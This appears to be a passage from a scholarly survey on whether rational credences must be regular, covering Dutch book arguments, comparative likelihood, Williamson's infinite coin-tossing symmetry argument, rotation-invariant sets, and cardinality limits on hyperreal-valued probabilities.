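2. When an agent learns B, she replaces P(A) with P(A|B).
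3. P(A|B) means P(A ∩ B)/P(B), so if P(A) = 0 it is either 0 or undefined.
4. Therefore an agent with credence 0 in A will never have a high credence in A, whatever she learns.
5. For any possible A, some evidence would make a reasonable agent highly confident of it.
6. So reasonable agents never give credence 0 to something possible.

If conditional credence is basic, an agent can come to believe something that had credence 0, but only on evidence that also had credence 0. Suppose she gives credence 0 to a fair coin landing heads on every toss, and also to it landing heads on every toss after the first. Her credence that every toss lands heads, given that every toss after the first does, can still be 1/2. Someone might object that nobody can observe infinitely many tosses, so such propositions are never evidence. Easwaran replies that the fifth premise would then be false, because it is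 not stubborn to give a proposition credence 0 when nothing that could count as evidence supports it.

He adds that infinitesimal credences are stubborn in the same way. Let P(A) be an infinitesimal ε, and suppose the agent learns some B whose probability is at least 1/m for a natural number m. Since A ∩ B is part of A,

P(A|B) = P(A ∩ B)/P(B) ≤ ε/(1/m) = mε,

which is still infinitesimal. If ε is her credence that the coin lands heads forever, then after n heads it is 2ⁿε. A million heads in a row multiply it by 2 to the power of a million and leave it smaller than every positive real number. To raise it to a noticeable size, she must learn something that was itself minuscule. The proposition that every toss after the first lands heads has probability 2ε, because it leaves only the first toss open, and conditioning on it gives ε/2ε = 1/2. The agent with basic conditional credences gets the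 same answer from the same evidence.

The limitation matters more for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is probably fair but might have two heads. If her credence that it has two heads is one in a million, twenty heads in a row raise it to just over 1/2. If it starts as an infinitesimal δ, then after n heads it is 2ⁿδ/(2ⁿδ + 1 − δ), which is infinitesimal for every natural number n. She could watch the coin land heads for the rest of her life and remain almost certain that it was fair, even though her credences are regular. Anyone who values open-mindedness about such hypotheses should want to give them positive real credences, which regularity does not require once infinitesimals are allowed.

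A defender of regularity can point out that an infinitesimal credence ε in heads forever grows to 2ⁿε after n heads, whereas a credence of 0 stays at 0. But basic conditional credences also change with the evidence. Given that the coin lands either heads forever or tails forever, the agent's credence in heads forever is 1/2 before the first toss and 1 after she sees it land heads.

A related argument for regularity is that credence should match the strength of the evidence, so only incontrovertible evidence justifies credence 1. Tang suggests that this argument, like the worry about closed minds, is about certainty rather than credence 1. An agent who has credence 1 that the dart will miss 0.5, but is not certain of it, has not closed her mind to a hit. Easwaran's model already distinguishes credence 1 from certainty.

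Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, objects to the link between regularity and open-mindedness for reasons unrelated to infinity. People who know they are fallible might seem to need some credence in every coherent hypothesis, including that they are brains in vats. But an agent following this rule would have to spread her credence over an enormous number of propositions, and updating exactly by conditioning is computationally intractable even for modest collections of beliefs. Only an ideal reasoner could do it, and part of humility is knowing that one is not ideal. Greco suggests that people first build a small model of their situation and then use probabilities within it, so that their open-mindedness shows in what they include in the model.

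Greco's objection does not refute Lewis's requirement, which concerns ideal agents, but it makes regularity harder to recommend to human beings as a form of humility. The appeal to fallibility also conflicts with the probability axioms, which require credence 1 in logical truths. People make mistakes in arithmetic and logic too, so if the chance of a mistake ruled out credence 1, it would rule out credence 1 in logical truths as well.

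### A bet she can lose and cannot win

The usual betting argument for the probability axioms, the Dutch book argument, is that an agent whose credences break the axioms will regard each bet in some finite collection as fair or favourable, although together they are certain to lose her money. Shimony's strict coherence also forbids sets of bets on which she might lose and cannot win. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) reports that Shimony called his version "coherence" and that Kemeny called it "strict fairness". The usual name is now "strict coherence", which Tang credits to Carnap.

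For an agent who obeys the probability axioms, strict coherence is equivalent to regularity. If A is possible and P(A) = 0, then at her rate a bet that pays 1 dollar if A is true has a price of 0, and if she sells it she can lose but cannot gain. Conversely, suppose P is regular and she makes finitely many bets at her own rates. Her expected gain on each bet is 0, and so is her total expected gain. If she lost in some possible case and gained in none, her total expected gain would be negative, because the losing case would have positive probability. This proof also works for infinite sets of outcomes and hyperreal values, provided the number of bets is finite. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* (Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna) extends the equivalence to logics in which a statement can be partly true.

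Easwaran states the argument for regularity as follows:

1. A rational agent regards a bet on A as fair, to buy or to sell, when its price is her credence in A times the stake. She regards it as favourable to buy at any lower price and favourable to sell at any higher price.
2. No rational agent regards a bet as fair or favourable if she might lose it and cannot win it.
3. Someone who sells a bet on A for nothing loses if A is true and gains nothing if it is false.
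4. Therefore no rational agent has credence 0 in a possible proposition.

The blog post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) puts the point in terms of dominance. Refusing to sell the bet is never worse than selling it, and is better if A is true. The post extends the argument to agents who have no credence of 0. Suppose an agent's only credences are 1/2 that tomorrow will be rainy and 1/2 that it will be rainy and hot. For £5 each, she will sell a bet that pays £10 if it rains and buy one that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. If it is rainy but not hot, she loses £10, and otherwise she breaks even. The post sketches a proof that such a set of bets exists whenever no regular probability function agrees with all of an agent's credences.

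Easwaran agrees that the agent should refuse to sell the bet for nothing, so he does not want to reply that a sure loss is irrational but a possible loss is not. Instead, he denies that credence 0 commits her to selling it for nothing. In his weaker version of the first premise, she regards a bet as favourable to buy at any price below her credence times the stake, and as favourable to sell at any price above it. The premise does not cover a bet at exactly that price.

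The ordinary Dutch book argument still works after this change. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. At her own prices, she pays 1.20 dollars for two bets that together return 1 dollar, so she loses 20 cents. If the prices drop to 59 cents each, both bets are favourable by the weaker premise, and she still loses 18 cents. The same adjustment works for any finite set of bets with a sure loss, because we can divide a small part of the loss among the prices. It does not work against credence 0 in a possible proposition. If the agent sells a bet on the proposition for even a hundredth of a cent, she gains that amount when the proposition is false, so she no longer faces a possible loss without a possible gain.

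A defender might restore the stronger premise by insisting that every bet has an exactly fair price. Easwaran replies that infinitesimal credences do not provide one if people pay in ordinary money. If an agent has credence ε in heads forever, a bet that pays 1 dollar on that outcome is favourable to sell at any positive real price and favourable to buy for nothing, so no real price is exactly fair. The defender could allow infinitesimal payments, such as tickets in a fair lottery on ℕ with a prize of 1 dollar. But such a ticket has an infinitesimal value only to someone who already has infinitesimal credences, so the argument would assume what it is supposed to establish.

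Easwaran's premise leaves open how an agent should judge a bet whose expected value is exactly 0. He suggests that she can look at the possibilities as well as the expected value. She should refuse to sell the bet on A for nothing, since she might lose money and cannot gain any, and should welcome buying it for nothing, since she might gain money and cannot lose any. He calls it the "numerical fallacy" to assume that the numbers representing someone's credences must settle such questions by themselves. Hájek similarly judges that an option paying a million dollars if the dart hits 1/2 is better than one paying nothing, although both have expected value 0. He takes this to be a counterexample to expected utility theory as usually interpreted. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek also argues that regularity itself conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action.

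The weaker premise should also appeal to those who accept countable additivity. Suppose that an agent judges even an infinite package of bets by judging each bet in it. If she regards 0 as a fair price for a bet on each point of the dart's interval, she will sell all those bets for nothing and then pay out 1 dollar wherever the dart lands. The standard uniform probability on the interval would then be irrational. Under the weaker premise, she sells each bet only at a positive price, and the sum of uncountably many positive numbers is infinite, so she cannot lose. In the lottery on ℕ, however, infinitely many positive prices can add up to less than the 1 dollar she must pay out, so an agent with credence 0 in each ticket still loses. The weaker premise therefore supports additivity for countable collections but not for uncountable ones, which is what standard probability theory assumes. This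 argument depends on judging infinite packages bet by bet, which a defender of fair infinite lotteries has reason to reject.

In Timothy Williamson's more dramatic version, an agent with credence 1 in a proposition should agree, for a penny, to be tortured if the proposition is false. Easwaran replies that this argument rules out too much, since it would also count against credences slightly below 1. It counts against infinitesimal credences as well, because if the agent's credence that she will lose is an infinitesimal ε and torture is only finitely bad, the expected disutility of the torture is infinitesimal and the penny outweighs it.

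Tang finds a separate gap in Shimony's reasoning. An agent with credence 1 in a proposition risks a loss only if there is a possible case in which she bets on it and it is false. No one can bet on her own existence and lose, although she might not have existed. So strict coherence does not require regularity when "possible" means logically possible. This objection does not apply to minuscule events, because an agent can bet against the dart hitting 0.5 and lose.

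### What the number 0 stands for

The last argument treats credences as a measure of how likely an agent finds things:

1. A possible proposition is more likely for an agent than a contradiction.
2. If A is more likely than B for a rational agent, then P(A) > P(B).
3. If B is a contradiction, then P(B) = 0.
4. Therefore, if A is possible, P(A) > 0.

Hájek notes that credences that violate regularity blur distinctions throughout the range from 0 to 1. If an agent has credence 0 that the dart hits a given point, adding that point to a region does not change her credence that the dart hits the region, whether that credence was 0, 0.1 or 0.9.

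Easwaran thinks that the second premise is another case of the numerical fallacy. The number P(A) is only part of the mathematical description of the agent's opinions, which also includes the set Ω and her conditional credences. He proposes two ways of using these to compare propositions:

- **By inclusion:** A is more likely than B if P(A) > P(B) or if B is a proper part of A.
- **By conditional credence:** A is more likely than B if P(A|A ∪ B) > P(B|A ∪ B).

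Ranking propositions by set inclusion and ranking them by conditional credence both place every possible proposition above the impossible one, because the empty set is a proper subset of every other set, and P(A|A) = 1 while P(∅|A) = 0. Both also rank a win for ticket 4 or 9 above a win for ticket 4. Conditional credence can compare sets even when neither contains the other. For example, given that 4, 5 or 9 wins, the agent's credences in {4, 9} and {5} are 2/3 and 1/3.

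Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, argues that both proposals fail, along with a third from de Finetti that compares two events by their credences conditional on exactly one of them happening. Thong takes each proposal as a full account of the agent's ranking, so that the agent ranks A as more likely than B if and only if the proposal's condition holds.

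His counterexample uses the dart. Let [0.1, 0.2] be the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 with both endpoints, and let [0.1, 0.2) be the same interval without 0.2.

1. The agent ranks every possible event above the impossible one, and adding the same disjoint event to both sides of a comparison does not change it. So adding the point 0.2 makes a hit more likely, and [0.1, 0.2) is less likely than [0.1, 0.2].
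2. The throw is fair and the two stretches are equally long, so [0.1, 0.2] is exactly as likely as [0.8, 0.9].
3. Therefore [0.1, 0.2) is less likely than [0.8, 0.9].

None of the three proposals gives this result. The real-valued credence in each stretch is 0.1, and neither stretch contains the other. Given that the dart hits one of them, the credence in each is 1/2. The stretches have no points in common, so de Finetti's comparison is equivalent to this one. The assumptions behind the example are consistent, since DiBella has constructed a ranking of the events on the interval that satisfies all of them.

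Opponents of regularity can deny that a possible event must be more likely than an impossible one, and Thong lists Williamson, Pruss and Matthew Parker among those who do. They can also point to intuitions that conflict with ranking events by set inclusion. In *An Infinite Lottery Paradox*, Norton and Parker (2021) argue that, in a fair infinite lottery, the intuition that a multiple of 4 is strictly less likely than an even number is apparently as strong as the intuition that the two are equally likely. Inclusion supports the first intuition, and renumbering the tickets so that the even numbers become the multiples of 4 supports the second.

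Thong suggests keeping only half of a proposal, for example that greater credence in A than in B given A ∪ B is sufficient, but not necessary, for A to be more likely than B. Every possible event still ranks above the impossible one, and the counterexample no longer applies. The drawback is that the agent's credences and the set Ω do not explain why she ranks [0.8, 0.9] above [0.1, 0.2).

Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, gives a reason to doubt that any better condition built from the same materials could settle every comparison. Thong proves that four claims are inconsistent: (1) rational credences are real-valued; (2) set relations and inequalities between credences, conditional or not, settle when an agent is more confident in one event than in another; (3) if an agent's credence in A is greater than her credence in B, conditional on A ∪ B, she is more confident in A than in B;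 and (4) each of two particular rankings of the events in a lottery on ℕ is one that some rational agent could have. Anyone who keeps the first three claims must therefore say that at least one of the rankings is irrational, and Thong finds it at least plausible that both are rational.

Thong concludes from the dart example that Easwaran's attack on the argument from the meaning of 0 fails. That goes too far, because refuting Easwaran's replacements for the second premise does not show that the premise is true. An opponent can say that an agent's ranking of events is a basic fact about her, beyond her credences and the possibilities she leaves open, and that no numbers have to represent it. But the opponent then admits that real-valued credences, sets and conditional credences together do not fully describe what the agent thinks, which is much of what defenders of infinitesimals have claimed.

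Hyperreal credences give the right answer for the dart. If intervals of equal length that include their left endpoint and exclude their right one are equally probable, then [0.8, 0.9] is more probable than [0.1, 0.2) by the probability of one point. Easwaran objects that such credences also introduce differences that no one intends. In the hyperreal lottery, for example, the odd numbers can be more probable than the even numbers by exactly the probability of one ticket, only because of the choice of ultrafilter.

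This argument for regularity holds up best, because the reply to it has a real drawback. An opponent must treat the agent's ranking as basic, leave some comparisons unexplained, or deny that possible events are always more likely than impossible ones. The argument supports a regular ranking more directly than regular numerical credences, and getting from the ranking to the numbers still requires the disputed second premise. But an opponent who accepts only the ranking still faces the problem with conglomerability, because DiBella's theorem applies to the ranking itself.

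## Symmetry: Williamson's coins and rotated sets

An agent with regular credences is more confident that a coin will land heads forever than that a contradiction is true. She must also be more confident in some events than in others that seem to differ only in when or where they happen. The best-known argument from this kind of symmetry is Williamson's (2007), which aims to show that the probability of heads forever is exactly 0, even if infinitesimal values are available.

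### Two coins

Someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, starting at second 1. Beside it, someone else tosses an exactly similar coin once a second forever, starting at second 2. Consider three events:

- F: the first coin lands heads on every toss.
- R: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
- S: the second coin lands heads on every toss.

Williamson's argument has three premises:

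1. P(F) = ½ · P(R). For F to happen, the first toss must land heads and R must happen too, and the first toss is fair and independent of the others.
2. P(F) = P(S). A run of heads is equally likely whenever the tossing starts, and the coins are exactly alike.
3. P(S) = P(R). From second 2 onwards the two coins are tossed side by side, and an earlier toss of the first coin makes no difference to its later ones.

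Premises 2 and 3 give P(F) = P(R), and premise 1 then gives P(F) = ½ · P(F). The only number, real or hyperreal, that equals half of itself is 0. So P(F) = 0, although F is possible.

An agent with regular credences who accepts premise 1 has P(R) = 2P(F), where P(F) is positive. P(S) cannot equal both P(R) and P(F), so she has to reject premise 2 or premise 3.

Standard probability theory satisfies all three premises because it gives each event probability 0. But Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, notes that this is no argument against defenders of infinitesimals, who have given up the countable additivity from which the standard theory gets these zeros. Williamson argued instead from the similarity of the events. If we match each toss of the first coin with the next toss, every toss in F has a partner in R, and the two series have the same physical structure.

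Parker gives a reason why such likeness should matter. The laws of physics are the same at every time and place, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on the qualitative features of the local circumstances. Events that differ only in when and where they happen therefore have the same chance. By Lewis's principle that credences should follow known chances, an agent who knows all this should give them the same credence.

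### A set that rotates onto part of itself

The same conflict arises on a circle, without an infinite series of tosses. Rotating a point p₀ by one radian again and again gives the points p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Because π is irrational, no number of these rotations adds up to a whole number of full turns, so the points are all different. Rotating the set C = {p₀, p₁, p₂, …} by one radian moves each point to the next, so the result is C without p₀.

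If rotation does not change probabilities, C and C \ {p₀} have the same probability. By finite additivity, P(C) = P({p₀}) + P(C \ {p₀}), so P({p₀}) = 0. A regular probability defined on these sets therefore cannot be invariant under rotation. Bernstein and Wattenberg gave a version of this argument in 1969. Shifting the tickets of a lottery on ℕ by one place has a similar effect, but a defender of regularity can reply that the ticket numbers are only labels, which is harder to say about positions on a circle.

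This argument needs only one dart throw in a finite region. It assumes that a perfectly symmetric throw is possible, but not that laws and local circumstances determine chances. Parker does not claim that real throws are perfectly symmetric, and he accepts that a defender of regularity can always say that a law implying perfect symmetry is wrong by an infinitesimal, which no observed frequencies would reveal. But a perfectly symmetric throw seems at least as conceivable as the fair lottery on ℕ, which infinitesimal probabilities are meant to describe.

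Parker's *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* gives examples in which the original and rotated sets do not overlap. These answer the natural reply that the rotated set is less probable because it is only a part of C. Let c = √2 − 1, about 0.414, and let X contain the fractional parts of 0, c, 2c, 3c and so on, which begin 0, 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657. If we add c to every member of X and subtract 1 whenever the result is 1 or more, we get X without 0. Points below 1 − c, about 0.586, move right by c, and the others move left by 1 − c.

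We can divide X into the members below 0.3, those from 0.3 up to 1 − c, and those from 1 − c upwards. Each part moves as a block by more than the length of the stretch that contains it, so it does not overlap its shifted copy. If every part were as probable as its shifted copy, X would be as probable as X without 0, which contradicts regularity. So at least one part differs in probability from its shifted copy. Regular probabilities also change under some reflections, since any translation consists of two reflections.

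The sets in these examples are countable, bounded and explicitly described, unlike Vitali's unmeasurable set, whose construction depends on the axiom of choice. The proofs use little more than finite additivity and the rule that adding a positive amount makes a value larger, so replacing the hyperreals with another number system would not help.

Parker concludes that if chances are regular, then either the laws of physics vary across space and time, or they do not determine chances, or events like these have no chances. For credences, he concludes that regularity rules out equal confidence in perfectly symmetric events, however symmetric the agent's information is. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that if a problem about a dartboard does not mention its position or orientation, the answer should not depend on them. Parker has doubts about Jaynes's general theory, but thinks rotationally symmetric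 credences are surely appropriate in some situations.

Someone might object that no measurement could show whether a dart had hit a point in C, so the question of its probability is meaningless. Parker is not certain that the question has a meaning. But he points out that idealised cases like this led people to introduce infinitesimal probabilities, so a defender of regularity who dismisses such cases loses her reason for wanting infinitesimals.

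### Which symmetries can a regular probability keep?

Some symmetries are compatible with regularity. Pruss (2020), in *Non-classical probabilities invariant under symmetries*, proves exactly when a regular hyperreal probability, defined on every set of outcomes, can be invariant under all the symmetries. Such a probability exists if and only if no finite number of the symmetries, applied repeatedly in any order without leaving the set of possible outcomes, can take a single outcome to infinitely many different ones. Equivalently, no set of outcomes can be cut into finitely many pieces that the symmetries rearrange into a proper part of the set.

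For example, suppose a coin is tossed forever and each symmetry reverses the results of some chosen tosses, such as toss 5 or all the even-numbered tosses. Reversing the same tosses twice restores the original sequence, and the order of the reversals does not matter. Combining k reversals therefore produces at most 2ᵏ sequences from any starting sequence, so a regular probability can be invariant under every reversal. The proof counts members of finite sets closed under the chosen symmetries, much like the earlier construction that made each toss fair.

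If a series of tosses extends infinitely in both directions, no regular probability on all sets of sequences is invariant under shifts, because repeatedly shifting a sequence with exactly one head by one place gives infinitely many different sequences. On the circle, a rotation by one radian causes the same problem, but a rotation by a rational fraction of a full turn does not, because repeating it eventually brings every point back to where it started. Some regular probability is therefore invariant under all the rational rotations.

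Pruss also shows that replacing numerical probabilities with a ranking of events does not help, because the same condition determines whether a regular ranking can treat every event and its transformed copy as equally likely. Excluding complicated sets would not help either, because if a conflict arises at all, it arises for some countable set.

A weaker requirement is that shifting two events by the same amount should not change which of them is more likely. Some regular rankings for a lottery on all the integers, negative as well as positive, meet this requirement. But Pruss proves that any such ranking either ranks "the winner is at least n" above "the winner is below m" for all m and n, or does the opposite for all m and n. A ranking of the first kind makes the winner more likely to be above a trillion than below it, which hardly fits a fair lottery.

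Fair coins seem to have shift symmetry as clearly as they have reversal symmetry, so Pruss thinks it is ad hoc to keep one and give up the other. He argues that standard real-valued probability has the advantage of preserving both, although it is not regular and leaves some sets without a probability.

### Are the events really alike?

The philosopher Ruth Weintraub replied to Williamson in 2008 that the events differ physically because the second coin is tossed at only some of the times at which the first is tossed. She later suggested to Parker that the events might differ in duration, just as heating a rod for longer changes the result. Parker answers in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* that on the usual understanding both series last equally long, namely forever, and differ only in when they start. The example with X also avoids Weintraub's reply, since neither a part of X nor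 its shifted copy contains the other.

In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, Colin Howson (2017) disputes Williamson's claim that the two events are isomorphic, meaning alike in structure. In the usual model of the first coin, the outcomes are infinite sequences of heads and tails. F contains one sequence, heads forever, and R contains two, because the first toss may land either way. The two sets therefore cannot be matched one to one, so the events are not isomorphic. Howson concludes that the example shows a failure of a basic property of shifts, not of regularity.

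The shift deletes the first toss and renumbers the rest. In the standard theory of independent, identical tosses, the shifted sequence has the same probability as the original of belonging to any given set. But the shifted sequence is heads forever exactly when R happens, and for a regular probability R is twice as probable as F. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, restates the argument in terms of shifts, so that it no longer depends on the isomorphism claim, and maintains that it still fails. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, adds that Bernstein and Wattenberg's results had in effect refuted the argument long before Williamson published it.

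These replies show that a fair coin with P(R) = 2P(F) involves no contradiction, but Williamson's argument did not need one. Parker points out that Williamson uses "isomorphic" to describe physical events, not sets of sequences, and that the isomorphism pairs individual tosses. R can be described as "the first toss lands heads or tails, and the others all land heads", just as winning the lottery can be described as winning and having tuna for lunch or winning and not having it. But the first toss is no more part of R than lunch is part of winning. Howson and Parker agree that a regular probability is not shift-invariant, but disagree about whether to reject shift-invariance or regularity.

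Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers say that Williamson switches between two models. If we number the tosses from the first coin's first toss, F is the set containing only the all-heads sequence. If we number them from its second toss, R is that set. So the probability of F in the first model equals the probability of R in the second, but this does not mean that F and R have the same probability in a single model. Parker replies that Williamson's claim is about any one accurate model. If the events are alike, a model that gives R twice the probability of F is inaccurate, however consistently it numbers the tosses. The argument about the circle uses one probability function and one labelling throughout, so it cannot rest on such a switch.

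Benci and colleagues apply the same diagnosis to an argument of their own. Suppose we have a fair lottery on infinitely many tickets and remove one ticket from the urn before the draw. If each ticket had probability 1/α, each remaining ticket now seems to have probability 1/(α − 1). But the urn looks just as it did before, so the probability should still be 1/α. Benci and colleagues answer that the two values come from two models. Parker rejects this answer, but he also finds a gap in the argument, because removing a ticket is not the same as learning that it lost. We therefore need not accept that the other tickets' probabilities go up.

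A more modest position is that regularity holds except where a symmetry conflicts with it. Parker objects by imagining a lottery machine for which the urn argument works. Someone then adds a device that changes the mechanism if a ticket is missing, and the argument no longer applies. But when all the tickets are present, the new machine works exactly like the old one, so it would be odd if its chances were regular and the old machine's were not.

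Easwaran suggests that S may be incomparable with F and R, rather than as likely as each of them. This would block the argument, because S can be incomparable with both while R is more likely than F, whereas if S were as likely as each, F and R would be equally likely. Ranking events by inclusion gives this result, since F is a part of R and S neither contains nor is contained in either. The suggestion works for Easwaran, who gives all three events credence 0 and compares them by other means. It is less useful to someone with hyperreal credences, because any two hyperreals are either equal or one is greater. She would have to represent her opinions by several credence functions that disagree about S.

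### Chance, and the choice of a model

Thomas Hofweber defends infinitesimal chances by denying that laws and local circumstances determine every chance. He holds that, as a conceptual truth, any event that happens had a better chance than something incoherent. It would follow that heads forever has a positive chance and that the chances of F and R differ, despite the physical symmetry. Parker says that if regularity has this weighty consequence, we should be very sceptical of the arguments for regularity. Even if Hofweber is right about chance, an agent may not know the chances. If her credences are regular, she must still treat two exactly similar coins differently, though her information gives her no reason to.

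Bottazzi and Katz call the assumption that F and R are alike the "shift-invariance hypothesis", and consider it a habit carried over from models without infinitesimals. The hypothesis depends on numbering the tosses by the natural numbers, so that there is no last toss. If the first coin is instead tossed H times, where H is an infinite hypernatural number, then P(F) = 1/2ᴴ and P(R) = 1/2ᴴ⁻¹. If both coins stop at second H, the second coin is tossed one time fewer than the first, so S is as probable as R and premise 2 is false. If the second coin is also tossed H times, S is as probable as F. Premise 3 is then false because S involves one more toss than R, made after the first coin has stopped.

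The puzzle remains for a series with no last toss, where every toss can be matched with the next one.

Internal models also have exact symmetries. On a circle with N equally spaced points, where N is infinite, the counting measure is unchanged by any rotation through a multiple of 1/N of a full turn. If N is the factorial of an infinite number, these rotations include every rational fraction of a turn. Bottazzi and Katz prove that no hyperfinite model of the circle is invariant under all real rotations. However, the exact equality described earlier for arcs of the same length extends to all sets of equal length in any family of measurable sets that is closed under complements and finite unions, includes those arcs, and has no non-empty member of length 0. Bottazzi and Katz acknowledge that the last condition excludes most of the sets used in symmetry arguments, and it excludes C and X.

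### Is invariance up to an infinitesimal enough?

In the circle models that Bottazzi and Katz describe, as in Bernstein and Wattenberg's model of the dart, rotating a set that has a length changes its probability by at most an infinitesimal. For C, the change is small even relative to P(C). If the points are equally probable, C is more probable than any finite number of its points together, so removing one reduces its probability by an infinitesimal fraction.

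An agent with hyperreal credences cannot dismiss such differences merely because they are infinitesimal, since she adopted those credences to represent the infinitesimal difference between 0 and her credence in heads forever. She could say that only some infinitesimal differences express her opinions, but then she needs a way to tell which ones do.

The coins present a harder problem because R is twice as probable as F, and conditioning can turn a difference in proportion into a difference in credence that isn't infinitesimal. Suppose that P(S) = 2P(F), and that the agent learns that at least one of the two coins landed heads on every toss. If she treats the coins as independent, she can neglect the possibility that both did. Her credence is then about 2/3 that it was the second coin and 1/3 that it was the first, although the coins are exactly alike. If she sets P(S) = P(F) instead, the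 same imbalance appears between S and R, whose tosses happen at the same times.

No compromise value for P(S) removes the problem. P(R)/P(F) = 2 is the product of P(S)/P(F) and P(R)/P(S), so at least one of those ratios is √2 or more. The best she can do is make both equal to √2. Then, for each pair of events, her credences given that at least one of the two happened are about 59% in one and 41% in the other.

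An agent who keeps real values and takes conditional credences as basic has a version of the same problem. Her credence in F given R should be 1/2. But suppose she is equally confident in F and S given that at least one of them happens, and equally confident in S and R given that at least one of those does. The rules for conditional credences then make her equally confident in F and R given R, so her credence in F given R would be 1. Pruss proves more generally that, for a series of tosses infinite in both directions, no basic conditional probabilities defined on all sets of sequences are invariant under both shifts and reversals of finitely many tosses. The ratio formula with standard real values avoids the conflict by leaving these conditional credences undefined, so an agent who relies on it has no opinion about which coin landed heads forever, even if she learns that one did.

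## Which number system, and which infinitesimal

Someone who wants regular credences must choose a number system that contains infinitesimals, and then a particular infinitesimal for each minuscule event. Critics argue that no number system is large enough for every set of outcomes, and that nothing about an agent could make her credence one infinitesimal rather than another.

### A spinner with hyperreal positions

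In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek compares the dispute to "a kind of arms race". Opponents of regularity point out that a dart can hit more points than a real-valued probability function can give positive probability. Defenders replace the real numbers with the hyperreals. Hájek then imagines a spinner that can stop at any hyperreal between 0 and 1. If defenders move to a still richer system, he imagines a spinner whose positions are the numbers of that system, and so on.

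Pruss turned this idea into a theorem, which he sketched in a blog post, *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (2012), and published in *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2013). If a set Ω has more members than a number system has numbers, then no regular probability defined on all subsets of Ω takes its values in that system.

To see why, put the members of Ω in some order, which the axiom of choice allows. For each member x, let B(x) be the set of members that come before x. If x comes before y, then B(x) is a proper part of B(y), because x belongs to B(y) but not to B(x). Regularity then makes B(x) less probable than B(y). So different members of Ω yield different probabilities, and the number system must contain at least as many numbers as Ω has members. The proof relies only on finite additivity and the rule that adding a positive value makes a sum larger, so it applies to almost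 any number system that could supply probabilities.

Hájek's spinner has exactly as many positions as there are hyperreals, so this proof does not quite cover it. Mancosu and Massas show that regularity also fails when Ω has as many members as the system has numbers. They use a result that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1904. If a function f assigns a member of X to every subset of X, then two of those subsets, a set B and some proper part A of it, must get the same member.

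We can find them by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding the member of X that f assigns to the current set, through infinitely many stages if necessary. The set cannot grow forever, because it is always a subset of X. So at some stage f assigns to the current set B a member x that B already contains. We added x at an earlier stage because f assigned it to the set A that we had then. So f(A) = x = f(B), and A is a proper subset of B because x is in B but not in A.

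If Ω and the number system are the same size, we can pair each number with an outcome. A probability on all subsets of Ω then amounts to a function of Zermelo's kind, so it gives some event the same value as a proper part of that event and is therefore not regular. Mancosu and Massas show that as many single outcomes get probability 0 as there are numbers in the system.

Their theorem also limits the hyperreal system built from sequences of real numbers indexed by the natural numbers. This system has only as many members as there are real numbers, because there are only that many such sequences. It is large enough for the lottery on ℕ, but the dart's interval has just as many points as the system has members, and there are just as many infinite sequences of tosses. The system therefore cannot supply regular probabilities for all sets of points or all sets of toss sequences. Bernstein and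 Wattenberg's measure for the dart needs a larger hyperreal system.

### Fitting the numbers to the outcomes

In *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, Hofweber replies that the theorem counts only against picking one number system for all purposes. He thinks we should look at the outcomes first and then choose numbers that suit them, as we already do when we measure the sizes of collections. The natural numbers measure finite collections and the infinite cardinal numbers measure infinite sets, but no cardinal number measures the collection of all cardinal numbers. Nobody concludes from this that the natural numbers are the wrong measure for finite collections.

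For every set Ω, some hyperreal system provides a regular probability on all subsets of Ω, and it can be infinitely close to any real-valued probability. NAP also fits its number system to Ω. It builds its numbers from assignments to the finite subsets of Ω, so a larger Ω gives a larger system.

Assuming the generalised continuum hypothesis, Mancosu and Massas show that a hyperreal system of a given infinite size can provide a regular probability on all subsets of Ω if and only if Ω is smaller than the system. The hypothesis says that no infinite size lies strictly between the size of a set and the size of the collection of its subsets. It follows that no single system works for every set of outcomes, although a large enough system can be found for any particular set.

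Hájek objects that a theory in which the range of probability functions can vary looks very different from Kolmogorov's, in which all probabilities are real numbers. Hofweber answers that only one clause of the axioms has to change, at least if we require just finite additivity. Under the changed clause, a probability function takes its values in a hyperreal system suitable for its events.

This seems a good reply for a single agent at a single time, since she has one set of possibilities and needs one system. If she starts to consider a spinner whose positions are the numbers she has been using, she has to move to a larger system, but it can contain her old one. However, she loses a common scale with other agents. Two agents with real-valued credences can always compare how confident they are that the dart will hit 0.5. If instead one agent uses numbers built for the dart and the other uses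 numbers built for Hájek's spinner, they can compare their infinitesimals only after someone decides how to place one system inside the other.

The size of the system matters much less if the agent does not have a credence in every set. Mancosu and Massas show that if she has credences only in finite sets and their complements, one infinitesimal ε is enough, however many outcomes there are. A set of k outcomes gets credence kε, and its complement gets 1 − kε.

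### Naming the system and naming the number

An agent who has a number system of the right size still has to use particular numbers from it. Hájek calls infinitesimal probabilities "ineffable", because nobody can say which infinitesimal a given event is supposed to have. The infinitesimal 1/α, for example, comes from a free ultrafilter, and nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter.

In 2004 the mathematicians Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah explicitly defined a particular hyperreal system. Roughly, their construction uses a whole collection of ultrafilters, which one can define without choosing any member of it. Bottazzi and Katz use this result to answer the charge that the hyperreals are arbitrary. They add that for certain infinite sizes there is only one "saturated" hyperreal system, apart from relabelling. In a saturated system, a sufficiently small collection of conditions has a solution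 if every finite part of the collection has one. Pruss, whom they criticise, agrees that the ineffability objection fails against the choice of a number system.

But defining a system does not define any particular infinitesimal in it. Suppose we could define an infinite hypernatural number H in Kanovei and Shelah's system. We could then call a set A of natural numbers large if H belongs to its hyperreal version ∗A. For every A, H belongs either to ∗A or to the hyperreal version of A's complement, so exactly one of the two sets is large. The other filter laws also hold, and no finite set is large because H is infinite, so we would have defined a free ultrafilter. Defining a positive infinitesimal ε would also define a free ultrafilter, since we could round 1/ε down to get H.

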